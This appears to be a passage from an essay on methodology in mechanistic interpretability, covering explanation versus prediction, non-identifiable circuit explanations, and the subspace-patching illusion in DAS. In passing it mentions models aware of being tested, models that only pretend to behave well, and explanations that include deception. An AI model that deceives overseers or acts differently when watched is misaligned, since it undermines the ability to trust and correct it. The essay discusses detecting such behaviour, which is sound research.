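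Now the researcher steers at layer 20, which should be too late to have an effect if the belief is right. If the chance of seeing no effect there is 80% when the belief is right and 20% when it is wrong, then seeing none raises confidence from 55% to 83%. This test is much more informative because steering would probably have had an effect if the belief were wrong. ROME's success was the weaker kind of evidence, since its edits worked about equally well wherever causal tracing located the fact.

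A false theory can be useful for centuries. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the example of Ptolemaic astronomy, which sailors used for navigation long after astronomers had shown it was wrong.

### When a sweep wins

An empirical sweep can beat a mechanistic idea even when the theory behind the idea is correct, because the sweep directly measures how well each option works.

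Shmueli also shows that a true formula can predict worse than a false one. Suppose the effect of steering at a layer really depends on two properties of the layer:

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. A researcher who knows this still has to estimate both coefficients from data. A rival who leaves out $x_2$ has a false formula but only one coefficient to estimate, and predicts better on average when

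$$\sigma^2 > \beta_2^2\, S.$$

Here $S$ is the sum, over the training examples, of the square of the part of $x_2$ that cannot be predicted from $x_1$. If the two properties are unrelated and $x_2$ has an average square of 1, $S$ roughly equals the number of examples. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.2 for 20 examples and 2 for 200. A sweep over formulas would therefore tend to select the false one with 20 examples and the true one with 200.

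A lost contest is evidence of a lack of understanding only if the theory still loses with plenty of data and on other models. Shmueli suggests using the best predictive model as a benchmark. A theory that predicts almost as well probably has little left to explain, while a large gap means there is still much to find out. A sweep can also serve as this benchmark. If the sweep keeps winning by a wide margin on fresh data, the theory is missing something that matters for the choice, though it may be right about the rest.

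### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities, so a model can be strong in one and weak in the other. The two can differ partly because theories are about concepts, while data are only measurements of those concepts. In the Claude experiments, the concept was awareness of being tested, and one measurement of it was how often the model mentioned a test. Shmueli wants researchers to decide in advance which quality they want and then report both. By this standard, a paper that explains a circuit should also report how well the explanation predicts new cases, and a paper about an accurate probe should say how the probe relates to any causal theory.

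The philosopher James Woodward holds that $C$ causes $E$ if some possible intervention on $C$ would change $E$. Hitchcock and Woodward require that the intervention influence the outcome only through the variables that are supposed to explain it. An explanation then lets people answer what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Woodward (1997) adds that the relation must stay the same when various other things change. Few relations do so without limit. For example, the force of a spring is proportional to how far someone stretches it only until the spring breaks.

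Someone who claims that a direction in a model represents the order of two names would therefore have to say how changing that value would change the output, and for which prompts and intervention strengths. They would also have to show that their intervention acts only through that value. The tools in the CHIVE tests did badly by this standard because they did not help anyone predict how changing the prompt would affect the output.

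Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, focuses more on the person who uses the theory. His *Scientific understanding* (2015) defines understanding a phenomenon as being able to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory must be intelligible, but it need not be true. According to a review of his later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one sign of intelligibility is that scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations. *Technological Understanding* (2025) explains that intelligibility is not intrinsic to a theory, because it depends on the skills of the people using it.

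The theory of attention sinks does well by this standard. Anyone who knows it can see, without calculating, why dropping the first few tokens would do so much damage. An automatically discovered circuit of 1,000 connections may reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still do badly, because nobody can reason with it.

The reviewer objects that just-so stories, made up to fit known facts, also seem to meet de Regt's conditions. Explanations of why a sweep's winner won are at obvious risk of being such stories. De Regt's view also seems to allow that navigators who used Ptolemy's system understood planetary motion, at least where its predictions were accurate. Many interpretability researchers want more than de Regt requires. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as seeking explanations that are falsifiable, causal and "ontic", meaning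 that they describe structures that really exist in the model.

### Many explanations of one network

A theory of a network's real structure is hard to confirm if several incompatible theories pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. If someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable under the field's own criteria.

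They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to do this in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". When both inputs are 1, the intermediate steps "A or B" and "A and B" are both true in the first method, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false in the second. The two methods are therefore different computations, although they always give the same answer.

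The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when their activations were swapped between inputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

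As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest did not solve the problem of having multiple interpretations.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. They include the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, which is less troubling than finding two different algorithms. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A language model handles far more varied inputs, but it also has far more parts in which to find a match. The researchers acknowledge their results may not carry over to such models, but think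 that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

They also discuss whether it matters if an explanation is unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but give the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that works, but someone who wants to know whether the model is deceiving people can't if one explanation includes deception and another doesn't.

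### The subspace-patching illusion

An intervention can also have exactly the expected effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input. Given $x$, it computes three hidden values and an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals $x$, which is passed through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

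Now suppose a researcher patches only the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. With $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the patched activation is

$$h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\,v,$$

where $h'$ comes from a run on another input. If $x$ is 1 and the other input is 5, then $h = (1, 0, 1)$ becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, so the direction seems to carry the input to the output. In fact, the patch picks up the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and writes it into $h_2$, a route the network never uses. This arguably breaks Woodward's rule, because the patch does not act through the variable that normally explains the output.

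Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction in layer 8 for the order of the two names. The hand-found circuit suggests that this layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) hardly matters for the task and that the residual stream carries the information. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

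| What the researchers patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that, like $h_1$, cannot influence the output by itself. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

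They think the same thing explains why ROME can edit a fact at a layer that doesn't store it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the edits almost completely stopped working.

Makelov and colleagues admit that a true explanation is hard to define, and that their result might instead mean the MLP contains two directions that both carry the order of the names but normally cancel out. They find this unlikely because their argument implies that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part.

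### The reply and a later test

DAS's inventors, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They say these effects simply reflect how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the copying network, for example, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. But the direction for $h_3$ also has a part that the output ignores, and when Wu and colleagues removed that part, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8.

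That calculation holds only if the remaining direction keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original experiments rescaled it to length 1 and say this would make the problem worse. In this example, rescaling removes the problem because the patch then gives 5 again. But it has the same effect on the misleading direction, so the test can't be used to distinguish the two. This makes the copying network a poor place to test for the illusion, although it illustrates it well.

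The reply's criticisms of the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so one that removes nearly half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. In the experiments on stored facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may work for no other fact and amounts to an instruction to return a given answer.

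More recently, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes much of what DAS finds to its training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning. In one test on film reviews, the learned direction changed the output three times as much as the whole activation did. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must have pulled the output back by about twice the whole effect. The DAS objective normally rewards larger effects, so training favors such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

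In the MLP from the indirect-object task, intervening on the learned direction removed 46.7% of the preference, but intervening on the whole activation increased the preference by 8%. The rest of the activation must therefore have offset the direction's effect by about 55 percentage points. This shows that a large effect from a learned direction is weak evidence by itself that the model uses that direction. It doesn't settle whether the direction is an illusion or one of two real components that cancel each other.

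### Understanding where nobody can check the answer

People who value understanding for its own sake can point out that a sweep needs a way to score its results. Nobody has a labeled set of real cases for testing whether a well-behaved model is only pretending, which is one of Gao's reasons for looking inside models. Other sciences also accept some theories without this kind of check. Shmueli cites Darwinian evolution as an advance that researchers cannot test for predictive accuracy.

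Critics reply that people most easily fool themselves here. When researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor whose design was fully documented, they got plausible results that missed how the chip works. They could recognize the mistake because they had the design to check against, and there is no such design for a brain or a language model.

One compromise is to test methods on models with a known mechanism before relying on them elsewhere. But a model trained naturally may not have learned the mechanism researchers expected, and a model forced to use that mechanism may be unlike the ones they care about. Success on planted mechanisms is therefore useful evidence only to the extent that the method keeps working as the models become more natural. It is reasonable to treat even a convincing theory as a hypothesis until it has passed some test of this kind.

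### Predictions that separate a mechanism from a fit

A researcher who has found a real mechanism should be able to predict more than the result they were trying to produce, including where the signal comes from and what reads it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual stream. They calculated the direction that most affects which name the name-mover heads attend to, and its cosine similarity with the direction found by DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that should write this information, according to the hand-found circuit, did write to the DAS direction. A direction that worked only by coincidence would not be expected to match on both counts.

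When two explanations fit equally well, the most informative experiment is one for which they predict different results. Suppose one explanation of the XOR network includes a certain neuron and another leaves it out. Resetting that neuron in the full network should change the output if the first explanation is right and have no effect if the second is. If the network has two redundant routes, researchers may have to disable both to see an effect, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Circuit faithfulness tests on ordinary prompts can miss such differences between explanations.

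The explanation should also hold for behaviour that nobody used to develop it. The indirect-object circuit passed such a test when repeating the other name confused the model, as the researchers had expected. Such predictions are most convincing when researchers write them down before the experiment, with a rough effect size, because almost any change can look like a success afterwards.

Predicting where an explanation will stop working also helps. The direction in GPT-2 small is supposed to indicate only whether the repeated name came first or second. If so, patching it in a sentence with three different names should not be able to make the model predict each of them in turn. If it could, the direction would have to carry something other than the order of two names.
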